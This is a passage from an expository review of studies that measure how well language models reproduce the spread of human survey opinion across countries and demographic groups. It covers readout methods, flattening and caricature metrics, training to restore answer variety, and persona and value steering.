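In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 66 countries and regions. They used OpinionQA's score, but asked each model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It did not match Chinese opinion especially well, even though it was developed in China and has a good command of Chinese.

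The geographic tilt that Durmus and colleagues found therefore persists in newer models from other developers, and with a different way of obtaining the answers. Liu and colleagues also found that the average of all countries' shares matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did. The model's scores were very similar across the countries it matched best. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned an average view across countries instead of each country's own.

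Some researchers treat the worldwide average of survey answers as a plausible target for a model that cannot match everyone at once. But this target would itself average out differences between countries.

Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared models' token probabilities with Pew surveys of religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories. On OpinionQA's score, GPT-4o mini reached 95.2% on questions that don't mention religion and 90.2% on those that do, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 94.6% and 89.9%. Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, concludes that popular models consistently fail to represent religious opinion.

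The results for these two models do not fully support the conclusion. On religious questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) barely changed for GPT-4o mini and improved by 0.018 for Gemini, so whether there is a drop depends on the measure. GPT-4o mini also scored lower on questions about demographic matters such as age and income (88.8%) than on religious ones.

Small open models showed larger failures. For Llama 3.2 1B in Taiwan, Shankar and colleagues report a JS of 0.88 with English prompts and 0.81 with Chinese ones, close to the maximum of 1, and an OpinionQA score of 0.95. These figures can hardly describe the same questions. On a four-option scale, a score of 0.95 means that answers need to move only 0.15 steps on average to match the survey, so TV is at most 0.15, and JS cannot be larger than TV. Most likely, the 0.95 refers to the non-religious questions and the JS values to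 the religious ones. If so, a single average over all the questions would have hidden a near-total mismatch on the religious ones.

### Three ways to read an answer distribution

All these results depend on the readout, the method a tester uses to get an answer distribution from a model. Santurkar, Durmus, Shankar and their respective colleagues used token probabilities. A tester can instead ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state percentages, as Liu and colleagues did.

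For one-letter answers, counting and token probabilities should agree apart from sampling noise if the tester samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how concentrated a model's choices are. At 1 the model draws tokens with their original probabilities, and near 0 it always picks the most likely one. The two methods can give different results when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) found this when models predicted whether shoppers would respond to offers. In 12 of 13 comparisons, models ranked customers more accurately when the researchers read the probability of "yes" directly than when the model wrote a rationale first. That task had correct answers, so it doesn't show which method is better for opinions, but it does show that a written rationale can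 change the result. The paper also notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.5 gives users neither token probabilities nor control over temperature. With such a model, a tester can only count answers or ask for percentages.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared readouts directly. They define the task as matching the answers of each group g to each question q, and the error as the average TV:

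error = average over g and q of TV(human shares, model's shares)

Their questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. They asked each model to answer as a group, such as Democrats or women, so the errors also reflect how well it can take on a group's views. To sample answers, they had the model write 30 in a row in one reply, such as "ABBBAAB…", instead of asking it 30 separate times. The model can then adjust the mix based on the letters it has already written, which it cannot do across separate conversations.

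| Average TV from human shares | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, has an error of 0.363. Unadjusted token probabilities did worse than this, while stated percentages did clearly better. The 30-answer figures include some sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true shares would have an average TV distance of 0.115 from them. This noise may explain part of the gap between 0.229 and 0.278. It doesn't affect token probabilities, because the tester reads them exactly.

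Meister and colleagues used a coin test to check whether a model can sample from a given distribution, separately from whether it knows public opinion. They gave the model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were often far from that bias, even though it could state the bias correctly and write a sequence of 30 flips that roughly followed it. Because the prompt included the bias, missing knowledge can't explain the mismatch.

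Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the groups' answers to the OpinionQA and book questions. The people's average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers do not consider this narrow advantage enough to justify using models in place of survey respondents, because people are known to misjudge what their political opponents think.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested models by asking repeatedly in separate calls, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Models tuned to follow instructions collapsed to a single answer. They did worse than their untuned versions in every model family where both were available, and the gap grew with each further stage of tuning. Yet the same models could describe the human distribution well in one call. These descriptions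 had less than half the error of the usual method, which collects answers from many simulated personas.

### Knowing that opinion is split

Of the two main readouts, token probabilities show how often the model would give each answer, while stated percentages show its estimate of how other people would answer. A model can accurately estimate that 40% of residents object to cameras in their neighbourhood and still answer "yes" every time a resident asks whether it supports them.

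Meister and colleagues say that token probabilities underestimate how well models can represent groups. This is right for forecasting a survey, but the percentages a model states make it look better than it is when the aim is to detect averaging out in the answers people receive. The high scores that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5 in 2025 therefore measure its knowledge of public opinion, and it could have had the same scores while giving every user an identical answer.

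*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026), by the same team, measures the gap between a model's token probabilities, which it calls "behavior", and the percentages the model states, which it calls "knowledge". The team asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries, and the most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of questions. A model might estimate that 55% of a country's people oppose a policy but answer "support" when responding as one of them.

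The stated percentages did better than the token probabilities because of how they spread answers across the options. When the researchers scored only the most likely answer, by its distance along the scale from the most common human answer, the readouts were about equally good. The researchers measured spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option gets every answer and 1 when all options get equal shares. For the camera question, a 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 and a 98–2 split has 0.14. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the average entropy was 0.75 for people, 0.32 for token probabilities and 0.85 for stated percentages.

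The models therefore behave as if people agreed far more than they do, but describe people as somewhat more evenly divided than they are. The error in the descriptions is much smaller, but it can make a model that has learned little about a population appear to understand it.

Liu and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly close matches between model answers and survey responses for Mongolia, and suggested that DeepSeek-R1 had picked up indirect information from regional media. *Speak vs. Know* offers a simpler explanation. Answers in Mongolia's survey are spread nearly evenly across the options, so any model that states roughly equal percentages matches them well. The percentages stated by another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although that model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

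To correct for this, the researchers combine the two readouts:

combined shares = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

The weight w is chosen to keep the combined shares near the stated percentages while usually giving the same top answer as the token probabilities. If a model's token probabilities are 98% yes and 2% no, and its stated percentages are 45% yes and 55% no, a w of 0.5 gives combined shares of 71.5% yes and 28.5% no. Averaged over the six models, agreement with the model's actual top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from the human shares also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. For OLMo, Mongolia fell from second to tenth.

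The mixture gives an analyst one summary of both readouts. It doesn't make the model's answers more varied, because the mixing happens after the model has responded, so a user who always gets the most likely answer will still get the same "yes". For a study of averaging out, the two original distributions are more informative than their mixture, since the distance between them shows whether the model lacks information about the disagreement or has that information but doesn't reflect it in its answers.

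### Restoring the spread

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers more varied. At a temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so the odds between two answers become the original odds to the power 1/T. In the earlier calculation for the camera city, feedback training turned odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A temperature of 10 takes the tenth root of those odds, which restores the original 60–40 split.

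The repair is exact only because that example assumed equal starting odds. Temperature also cannot change how the options rank by probability. If a model says yes 98% of the time and most residents say no, even an infinite temperature only brings it to 50–50. At a temperature of 10, a model writing whole sentences would choose its words almost at random, so the method works for one-letter answers but not for advice.

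Jo compared adjusting the temperature with further training on OpinionQA, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The training used log loss, a proper scoring rule, to move the model's probability for each option letter towards the share of people who chose that option. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.22 |
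| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Further training, on its training questions | 0.12 |
| Further training, on test questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing the human answers in advance, so the method isn't usable in practice and 0.11 is only a limit on what temperature can do. Training came close to this limit on questions the model had not seen. Jo also trained separate versions on single topics, such as religion, politics or the COVID-19 pandemic, and in nearly every case this brought answers on the other topics closer to the human shares. Training on politics or the pandemic helped especially with questions about trust in institutions.

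Effects on unrelated tasks were harder to predict. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo also trained a version on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where players guess what 100 people said. That version did better on MMLU but cut off about one in three of its short stories and often told jokes without a punchline. A 1B model has little capacity to spare, so larger models might keep their other skills better, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

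Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a model to sample from the distribution it was given. Their model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, is also small. Before training, when they described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. During training the model answers each prompt 64 times, and each answer earns a reward of

2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other 63 answers)

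If the target is 60% yes and the model answers yes 60 times and no 4 times, each "yes" gets a reward of 2 × (0.6 − 59/63), or about −0.67, and each "no" gets 2 × (0.4 − 3/63), or about +0.70. Training then makes the model less likely to answer yes. Because the method compares each reward with the average for all 64 answers, a prompt has no training effect when those answers are all the same. A model that always gives the same answer to each prompt would therefore need some other method to start varying its answers.

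To correct for noise, the researchers subtracted the total variation distance (TV) that a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. Training removed 80% to 92% of the remaining error on new prompts about GlobalOpinionQA questions and about drawing coloured balls from an urn. These prompts stated the target shares, so success on them shows that the model can follow a given distribution but doesn't show that it knows what people think. When the prompts omitted the shares and the model had to infer them, training still removed 56% to 69% of the error.

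MMLU scores fell by 2.1 percentage points as a result. In a separate experiment with coins, dice and similar distributions, Arabi and colleagues also tried log loss, the approach Jo used. Log loss lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points and scores on an instruction-following test by 23, while their own reward left both almost unchanged. The damage Jo saw may therefore come partly from the training method, not only from the goal of matching human shares.

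### What agreement can establish

A mismatch is often easier to interpret than a match. If a model puts 99% of its probability on one side of a question that divides the public, it has averaged out the disagreement, at least in that format. Close agreement could mean that the model has learned how opinion divides, that it spreads its probability evenly on questions where people happen to be evenly split, or that a developer trained it on similar surveys. The model may also match a country as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it.

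Agreement on multiple-choice answers also doesn't guarantee agreement in written ones. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary conversation, and Jo's experiment suggests they may not. Training on OpinionQA moved the model's option probabilities towards the public's. But when Jo asked the model for its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each, the answers showed no discernible difference from the original model's. The training apparently changed little beyond the model's answers to survey questions, although Jo read the written answers only informally and they came from one small model.

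A model can agree less with a survey simply because public opinion has changed since the survey was taken. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed better with the latest wave of the World Values Survey than with the two before it. Durmus and colleagues note that survey designers wrote their questions for people, so it is uncertain what the answers measure in a model.

Many survey questions don't ask respondents to weigh one value against another. The education question lets a respondent call more spending "a top priority" without saying what to cut or whose taxes to raise. Two people could both choose that answer but disagree completely about the cuts or taxes. A model could match the share of the public choosing each answer on hundreds of such questions, and we still wouldn't know how it handles a value tradeoff. The choice between a good democracy and a strong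 economy is more revealing because respondents must rank one above the other. But it still doesn't measure how much economic growth a respondent would give up for a given gain in democracy.

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark to maximise, because matching public opinion does not make an answer right. No single set of default answers could match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, so a developer who wants a higher score must first decide whose opinions to match.

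## Whether differences between groups survive

A model whose default answers can't match both Democrats and Republicans may be able to answer as either when prompted. To test this, researchers prompt it to answer as members of many groups and check whether the simulated groups differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Some studies find that models give nearly the same answers for different countries or religions, while others find that the answers depend almost entirely on the persona's politics or nationality.

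### How far countries stand from their average

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a score that separates flattening from caricature. For each survey question, they average the countries' answer shares, giving every country equal weight. They then measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between each country and that average:

CD = average over questions and countries of JS(country's shares, average shares)

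CDP = 100% × CD of the simulated countries / CD of the real countries

CD stands for cultural divergence and CDP for its preservation. A CDP of 100% matches the human level, lower values indicate flattening, and higher values indicate caricature.

The score exaggerates how much a model has changed the differences, because JS grows roughly with the square of a small difference. Suppose 90% of people in one camera district and 30% in the other want cameras, but a model gives 75% and 45%. The gap has halved from 60 points to 30, but the CDP is only 22%. Its square root, about 0.47, gives a better idea of how much of the difference remains.

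Before scoring any models, Chae and colleagues tested CDP on human answers to six World Values Survey questions from six countries. They moved each country's shares 20% of the way towards the average, which left 62% of the original divergence between countries. The JS between the altered and original shares was only 0.001, compared with a median of 0.235 for the models' errors. When they gave all six countries identical shares, JS rose only to 0.022. A model that got the international average right could therefore erase every national difference with little effect on JS, the usual score.

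They then had four open models answer as 300 people per country, using three kinds of persona. One prompt gave only the country and asked for "an average human being" born and living there. Another used a character profile expanded from a one-line sketch. The most detailed listed more than twenty attributes, from religion and politics to exercise habits. The results for Qwen3.5 27B on the World Values Survey questions were typical:

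| Persona prompt | JS from real answers (lower is better) | CDP | Approximate size of national differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% | 2.1 times the human size |
| Expanded sketch | 0.123 | 61% | 0.8 times |
| Detailed attributes | 0.085 | 27% | 0.5 times |

The detailed prompt has the best JS score, although it removes about half of the difference between countries. Chae and colleagues also used a personality test, for a total of eight combinations of model and questionnaire. The detailed prompt had the lowest JS in six of them and the lowest CDP in all eight, where its CDP ranged from 14% to 59%. The country-only prompt always exaggerated the difference, with a CDP of 184% to 501%.

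The design of the prompts may explain much of both errors. The detailed personas drew their attributes from the same lists in every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Australians had a similar mix of religions and political views before the model answered anything. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the flattening. The country-only prompt was the same for all 300 respondents, which gave the model little basis for varying its answers. If a model always answers "very happy" for one country and "quite happy" for another, the two countries count as completely different under JS.

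Sampling noise also makes flattened models look less flat. With K answer options, n simulated respondents per country and C countries, chance alone adds about

(K − 1)(1 − 1/C) / (8n ln 2)

to CD. For the personality test, which had five options and three countries, this is about 0.0016, a third of the human CD of 0.0047. The detailed prompt's CDP on that test was between 31% and 35% for three of the four models, about what a model with identical countries could score by luck. On the World Values Survey questions, noise adds only about 8 percentage points.

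A CDP near 100% doesn't mean the differences are the right ones, because CDP measures each group's distance from the average but not its direction. A model that swaps the opinions of the two camera districts scores exactly 100%. With the expanded sketches, Gemma 3 4B scored 99% on the World Values Survey questions, yet its JS from the real answers was 0.331, about fifteen times the distance between a typical country and the average. Chae and colleagues recommend also checking direction, such as whether the simulated countries come in the same order as the real ones. They also note that CDP can't separate culture from other causes of national differences, such as translation, survey year and sample make-up.

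### Training a model on many countries' answers

Developers can also train a model on survey answers from many countries instead of relying on a prompt. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six open models and 31 World Values Survey questions. They trained each model on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then tested it on 80 other people per country. The prompt gave each person's country, age, sex, region, education, social class and marital status.

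Zhang and colleagues calculate alignment and diversity from the same similarity score, S, and report both on a scale from 0 to 100. For ordered options, S is OpinionQA's formula applied to two single answers, so answers that are close get partial credit. For unordered options, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average S between the model's answer for a persona and the answer from the real person that persona represents. Diversity is the average of 1 − S between the model's answers for personas from different countries.

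Training raised alignment for all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but their answers became much more uniform. The ranges after training include a second version of each model, trained without data from the United States or Australia.

| | People | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Options used per question | 3.61 | 2.06–2.66 | 1.06–1.71 |
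| Answers matching the most common human choice | 50.0% | 38.5–41.6% | 45.8–57.7% |

The alignment score can reward this collapse because, as with accuracy in the camera city, varied answers lower a model's score unless it can give the unusual answer for the right persona. A human diversity of 37.9 means that two people from different countries have an average similarity of 62.1. If a program answered for each persona by copying a random person from another country, it would have the full human diversity but an alignment of only 62.1. Two of the trained models had higher alignments, 68.0 and 69.9, with diversities of 10.6 and 5.0.

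The sampling method probably accounts for another part. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0, so each model always gave its most likely answer. Even a model that had learned perfectly that a group splits 60–40 in favor of yes would answer yes for everyone in it. The 37.9 figure is also an unfair target for such answers, because it includes disagreements between people that nothing in their profiles predicts.

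Neither explanation covers the cases where models lost variety without settling on the majority's view. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on alignment, and a model that had learned how often people chose each answer would have given that answer at a temperature of 0. On a question about attending religious services, one version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people chose.

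Zhang and colleagues suspect that training concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. They recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question and found that, in most settings, less than 10% of the original set remained after training. They offer this as an interpretation, not proof of a cause. Training on any narrow task might also change which neurons are most active.

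Training on answers from all 14 countries had mixed effects on people whom the models already represented badly. For the Nigerian group with the lowest alignment, it raised the scores of three models and lowered those of the other three. The largest fall was from 51.5 to 37.6, for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the Western answers, which came from Americans and Australians, lowered all six scores.

### When group membership explains too much

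Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the opposite error. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent's demographic traits and asked the model either for that person's answer or for the probability of each option.

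They compared the models with simple predictors that use no language model. One, a lookup table, finds people with the same demographic traits and returns their most common answer. On the American questions it was right 58.9% of the time, and no language model did better. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey questions, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time when asked for a single answer.

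To see how strongly the models relied on group membership, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in answers that a trait explains:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

η² is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 when the groups have the same average and 1 when the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer. One question asked whether it is better for everyone if men work outside the home while women take care of the home and family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models.

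Chen and colleagues call this caricature and contrast it with the common worry that models flatten groups. But a high η² can arise in several ways. Suppose two groups of equal size rate street cameras from 0 to 100. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which is how far ratings typically fall from their group's average. Its square is the variation within groups.

| | Group averages | Spread within each group | Variation between groups | Variation within groups | η² |
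|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 and 60 | 30 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Model with the right gap | 40 and 60 | 7 | 100 | 49 | 67% |
| Model with half the gap | 45 and 55 | 3.5 | 25 | 12.25 | 67% |
| Model with twice the gap | 30 and 70 | 14 | 400 | 196 | 67% |

All three models understate the variation within groups, but only the last exaggerates the difference between them. The model with half the gap understates both, yet it has the same η² as the model that exaggerates the gap, so a tester has to report the gap between groups and the spread within them separately.

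Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups by comparing the share of each group that chose answers at the high end of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gap between the highest and lowest groups 2.3 times too large on the American questions and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey questions. When asked whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but the model's simulated respondents differed by 74. The model also picked the wrong group as the highest in 50% of American comparisons and 72% of World Values Survey comparisons. The high η² for these models therefore reflects exaggerated differences between groups as well as missing variety within them.

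*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) uses "flattening" to mean portraying a group as more uniform than it is, and treats this as a harm to the people portrayed. In the camera example, with half the gap and a spread of 3.5, almost no simulated members of the more privacy-minded group would strongly favour cameras, although many real members do.

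### Separating the profile from the person

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both kinds of variation on the same scale. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 attributes, including how much the respondent valued 21 goals such as security, freedom and following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as each persona.

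Suchecki and Florès used a regression to predict answers from the attributes, separately for people and for each model. They divided the results by the total variation in human answers:

variation explained by the persona = R² × variation in the model's answers / variation in human answers

R² is the share of a source's own variation that the regression predicts, so it can rise just because variety within profiles shrinks. Every figure below is instead measured relative to the total human variation, so the variation explained by the persona can rise only if the differences between profiles grow.

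| | Explained by the persona | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The predictable differences between profiles are too large, by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8 after taking square roots, while most of the variation among people with the same profile is missing. GPT-5-mini has less total variation than people do, so measuring only overall spread would reveal the flattening but not the exaggeration.

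Repeating a question restores little of the missing variation. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins, which are simulations based on detailed information about each person, in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. Suchecki and Florès report that the twins' answers varied less than the people's answers and that the average correlation between the two was only about 0.2.

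The study of European personas is relevant to value tradeoffs because it shows how models use a list of someone's values. Personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Country mattered correspondingly less in the models' answers than in people's. The models also tended to rely on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

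Real people connect their values to their opinions more loosely. One reason may be that the survey asks about each value separately. Someone can rate both security and freedom as very important, but those ratings don't show which they would give up in a particular case. A model that picks the value most closely related to the question replaces that person's weighing with a simple rule.

The design may have strengthened this effect. The values came last in the prompt, just before the question, and the researchers did not try another order. They also told the model it was playing a consumer, although the questions were about social and political attitudes.

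### How picking the likeliest answer distorts groups

Always giving each group's most likely answer can cause both flattening and caricature between groups. For example, a model might estimate exactly what share of each group supports cameras but always answer with that group's majority view.

| Real support in two groups | Simulated support | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 100% and 0% | 10 points | 100 points |
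| 90% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 30 points | 0 points |

If a model gives each group's majority answer, a slight difference between two groups becomes total opposition when their majorities differ, and a large difference disappears when their majorities agree. Even a model with perfect knowledge of public opinion could therefore make both errors on the same questionnaire.

One of Chen and colleagues' prompts encourages this tendency by telling the model to "predict how this specific person would answer". A forecaster aiming for accuracy would give the same answer for everyone with the same profile, so the full profile would explain all the variation in its answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because political views and other traits usually also explained too much of the variation when the models gave probabilities.

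The pattern also fits a recent test of digital twins by the Pew Research Center. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. The two rows of the table produce the same combination of seemingly opposite errors. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), an overview of the same research, reports that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

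### Smaller differences when the full probabilities count

If picking one answer inflates differences between groups, using a model's full probabilities should shrink them. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used the full probabilities of 11 open models in *Necessary for What?*. Each prompt gave a real American's answers to eight survey questions and, in the main condition, 15 demographic facts about that person. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities across each group's members, then compared the groups on questions from a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity.

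In the median model, differences between groups were about a fifth of their human size in both surveys. The models missed 55% of the real differences, and about one in nine of those they did show pointed the wrong way. Lack of information in the prompts does not explain this, because a logistic regression given the same facts and trained on other people's answers to the same questions missed only 19%. The regression kept 74% of the typical difference's size in the Pew survey and 55% in the other.

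The readout is only one reason these results differ so much from those of Chen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also counted only pairs of groups that differed by at least 5 points in real life, so their measure leaves out differences that a model invents. The most extreme caricatures that Chen and colleagues found were on questions where the real groups barely differed, such as confidence in banks. As for the readout, Wang and colleagues warn that drawing a single answer per respondent might enlarge the small differences they found. Chen and colleagues' results for their two kinds of prompt suggest that this effect depends on the model. On the World Values Survey questions, asking for probabilities instead of single answers reduced the median excess of η² over the human figure from 0.136 to 0.054 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 0.107 to 0.103 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

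The models preserved differences in people's circumstances much better than differences in their attitudes. On the Pew questions, the median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes, such as views on what the government should do. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%. A test that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore make a model look much better at representing groups' values than it is.

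Two examples show how the models got group differences in attitudes wrong. White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but in seven of the 11 models the two groups were within 5 points of each other. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely than Catholics to say this.

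Wang and colleagues tested five model families at two sizes, and in each family the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the Pew differences. Chen and colleagues did not find that larger models caricatured groups less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of demographic traits more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable model may therefore recover more real differences between groups and still overstate how much group membership matters.

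Even a difference of the right size can come from a demographic label instead of from the model's information about the people in the group. To check for this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles so that each person's earlier answers appeared with someone else's traits. The models' answers reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew survey when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when grouped by the respondents' true traits.

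For example, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. The median model's gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped shuffled answers by the income shown in the prompt, but 2 points when they grouped the same answers by people's actual incomes.

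Studies of simulated surveys, including the psychometric audit *Plausible but Not Valid*, commonly check whether a model reproduces known group differences. A model can reproduce many of these differences by using the demographic label and ignoring the person's other answers. The regression also followed the shuffled labels, since demographic traits do carry information, but it used the earlier answers more than the language models did and reproduced 27% of the differences when people were grouped by their true traits. The language models gave much less weight to people's earlier answers about the economy and the government than to their demographic labels.

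## Asking a model to take another perspective or weighting

A persona prompt is one way to steer a model towards a perspective, group or weighting of values. In a steering test, the tester collects the model's default answers, gives the instruction, asks the same questions again, and compares both sets of answers with independent evidence about the target. Without the default answers, the tester can see how closely the model matched the target but not whether the instruction brought it closer.

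### Movement and improvement

Wu and Bodhwani measure the effect of an instruction as

improvement = D(default answers, human target) − D(steered answers, human target)

where D is a distance such as total variation distance (TV). Suppose a model supports street cameras in 60% of samples, and a tester tells it to answer as residents of a district where 30% want them. Its default TV from the district is 0.3.

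| Support after the instruction | Change from default | TV from the district | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 30 points | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 60 points | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 points | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The model that drops to 0% changes its answers the most but ends up exactly as far from the district's views as it began. Its answers now stereotype everyone there as opposing cameras. A test that measured only change would rank this model as the most steerable of the four.

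The formula favours models with poor defaults. A model that starts at 35% can improve by at most 0.05, even if its steered answers match the district perfectly. A tester should therefore report both distances as well as the difference.

Wu and Bodhwani also want the improvement to hold when the instruction is reworded, since steering in cultural surveys can be erratic, and they want the model's unrelated abilities to stay intact. Another of their checks uses questions on which groups barely differ. If both camera districts hold the same view of street lighting, telling the model to answer for one of them should hardly change its answer. A shift of 30 points would show a difference that doesn't exist between the districts.

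### Steering towards a group

In an early test from 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer language models toward the views of 22 American groups on 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA. They told each model about the group in three ways: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, they kept whichever version brought the model closest to the group's real answers.

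Steering generally moved all but one of the models modestly closer to the groups. It tended to improve the match with every group by a similar factor, so models that matched some groups better than others by default still did so afterwards. The scoring was also generous because it used the human answers to choose the best of three prompts, which raises the score even if the prompts only change the model's answers at random.

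Describing a group's values may help a model take the group's perspective more than naming the group does. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) used 5% of the OpinionQA data for 22 groups to estimate how strongly each group's answers expressed various values, then put this profile in the prompt. The profile raised accuracy over a prompt with only the group's label, from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3 32B and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. The comparison is uneven because the profile contains information from the group's own answers. Another limitation is that accuracy measures how often the model gives the group's most common answer, which rewards averaging out.

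### Steering towards a value

No survey records how people who "strongly value security" would answer an open question, so a test of steering towards a single value needs evidence other than survey data. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave ten models 500 prompts and told them to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 values. Another language model then judged how far each response supported the value.

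Models' ratings of how strongly a text supports or opposes a value are unreliable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed in 48% of cases about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Kim and colleagues therefore had the judge rank each response among five reference texts of known strength. Ranking reduced the disagreement to 29%, which is still high.

Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed their answers most, both when told to endorse a value and when told to reject one. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. Gemma 3 27B was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, so its high score calls for some caution. The effect also depended on the value. Instructions about conformity had little effect in either direction, while models expressed more hedonism when asked but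 changed little when asked to express less. Default answers already supported security so strongly that most of the change was a drop in support.

Kim and colleagues report the steered score minus the default score, so these results show only how much the score changed. A model that responded to "slightly values security" by recommending extreme security measures would have a large gain even though it had misunderstood the instruction.

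Instructions about several values at once are closer to a real tradeoff, and models handled them less well. Models combined similar values roughly as requested, but when values were opposed, they tended to favour one. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they often reduced one sharply and the other only slightly. With five values in the prompt, whichever was labelled "strongly values" largely determined the result, and much of the stated balance was lost.

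### When one value moves another

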